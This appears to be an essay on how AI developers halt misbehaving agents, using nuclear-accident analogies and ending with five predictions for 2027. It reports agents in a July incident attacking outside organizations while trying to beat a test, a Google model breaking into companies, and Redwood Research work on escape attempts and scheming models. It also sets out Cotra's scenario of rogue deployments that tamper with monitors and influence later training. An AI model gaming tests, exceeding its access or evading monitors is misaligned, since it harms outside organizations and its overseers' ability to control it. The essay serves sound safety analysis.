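Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Chernobyl differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They emphasize that a nuclear reaction can change faster than its operators can respond, that it amplifies itself, and that the margin between normal operation and an explosion is narrow. They expect an AI much more capable than people to have the same dangerous properties, and its makers to have less theory to guide them and no second attempt if they fail.

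Chernobyl supports this argument better than it supports a warning about hesitation. The operators did press the emergency shutdown button, but the control rods had graphite tips that briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core. Pressing the button sooner might have helped, but the operators could not count on a button that could briefly speed up the reaction it was meant to stop.

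The Hugging Face attack did not have these properties. It took hours to spread, and OpenAI survived it and changed its rules. This is good evidence about the agents of 2026, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about much more capable ones. If developers have more failures they can recover from before they face one they can't, experience may make their halts faster. But if they can't recover from the first really serious failure, a good record with smaller ones offers little protection.

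Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that catching an AI in an escape attempt might not persuade its developer to stop using it, a forecast we can partly check. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes stopping as the simplest response, and one that developers might plausibly adopt as a policy. But Shlegeris thought that colleagues could dismiss one incident as a fluke, and that rivals would still be advancing. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* therefore considers what to do if a company knowingly keeps using a model that is scheming, or secretly working against it, while perhaps spending much more on reducing the danger.

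The events of July support half of this forecast. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that led the attack, as the stricter policy would require, but it kept GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, in service. It had a respectable reason, since the product version had more safeguards and OpenAI's experiments suggested that these greatly reduced the misbehavior, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model with paying customers. The attack is also imperfect evidence about the forecast, because most of the agents seem to have been trying to beat a test rather than escape from OpenAI permanently.

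Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack, is more worried about the next case. She wrote at the end of August that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies run inside a company without its knowledge. In her scenario, these copies could interfere with the monitors meant to find them and influence the training of later models. Staff might then get no alarm and have no stop mechanism they could trust. The monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood reported in October makes this easier to imagine, but nobody has publicly shown that agents have done it.

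Other critics object to treating AI as a special kind of danger. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil compares the attack to a computer glitch that canceled hundreds of American Airlines flights, according to Zee News. She argues that the airline could not have excused itself by claiming its computer was smarter than its staff, and that OpenAI shouldn't either. Constantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London likewise sees the attack as a company losing control of its own testing rather than a machine rebelling.

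They are probably right about much of July's failure, which involved tests that nobody was watching closely enough and a shared service with security weaknesses. But this makes industrial accidents more relevant, because the stuck valve at Three Mile Island was also an ordinary fault, and people still took more than two hours to recognize it.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly worked at X, has a better objection to the emphasis on halting. She warns that talk of a big off switch lets companies avoid the more basic problem of giving agents tools and passwords they don't need. An agent without a route to the internet can't attack another company while staff debate an alert. Removing needless access would prevent some emergencies and slow others down. But developers want agents to do useful work on real systems, so some dangerous access will remain.

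### Five predictions

If the argument is right, the following should happen by the end of 2027, except where an earlier date appears:

1. At least one large developer will disclose that its staff had an alert a day or more before they halted an agent, and that the agent harmed an outside organization in between. The prediction fails if no such case occurs and independent evaluators with access to the companies' logs confirm this. Silence alone would prove little. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked.

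2. When developers halt training or tests already under way for at least a week, more than half of those halts will follow harm to an outside organization. The prediction fails if most of them follow internal tests or near misses, as OpenAI's pause of its Astra work did in August.

3. OpenAI's staff will let the 30-minute limit pass without a pause in more than one in 20 of the serious alerts that they have not cleared. An independent audit that found them pausing in at least 95 percent of such cases, including unannounced drills, would refute this.

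4. Anthropic will start training its next model by the end of March 2027 without first publishing an outside evaluator's confirmation that it has met its new safety standard. A longer delay would refute this, and so would publishing the confirmation before training starts.

5. No leading developer acting alone will suspend all training of its most capable models for more than three months. A single suspension of that length would refute this, unless a government ordered it or the company's main rivals had agreed to stop as well.
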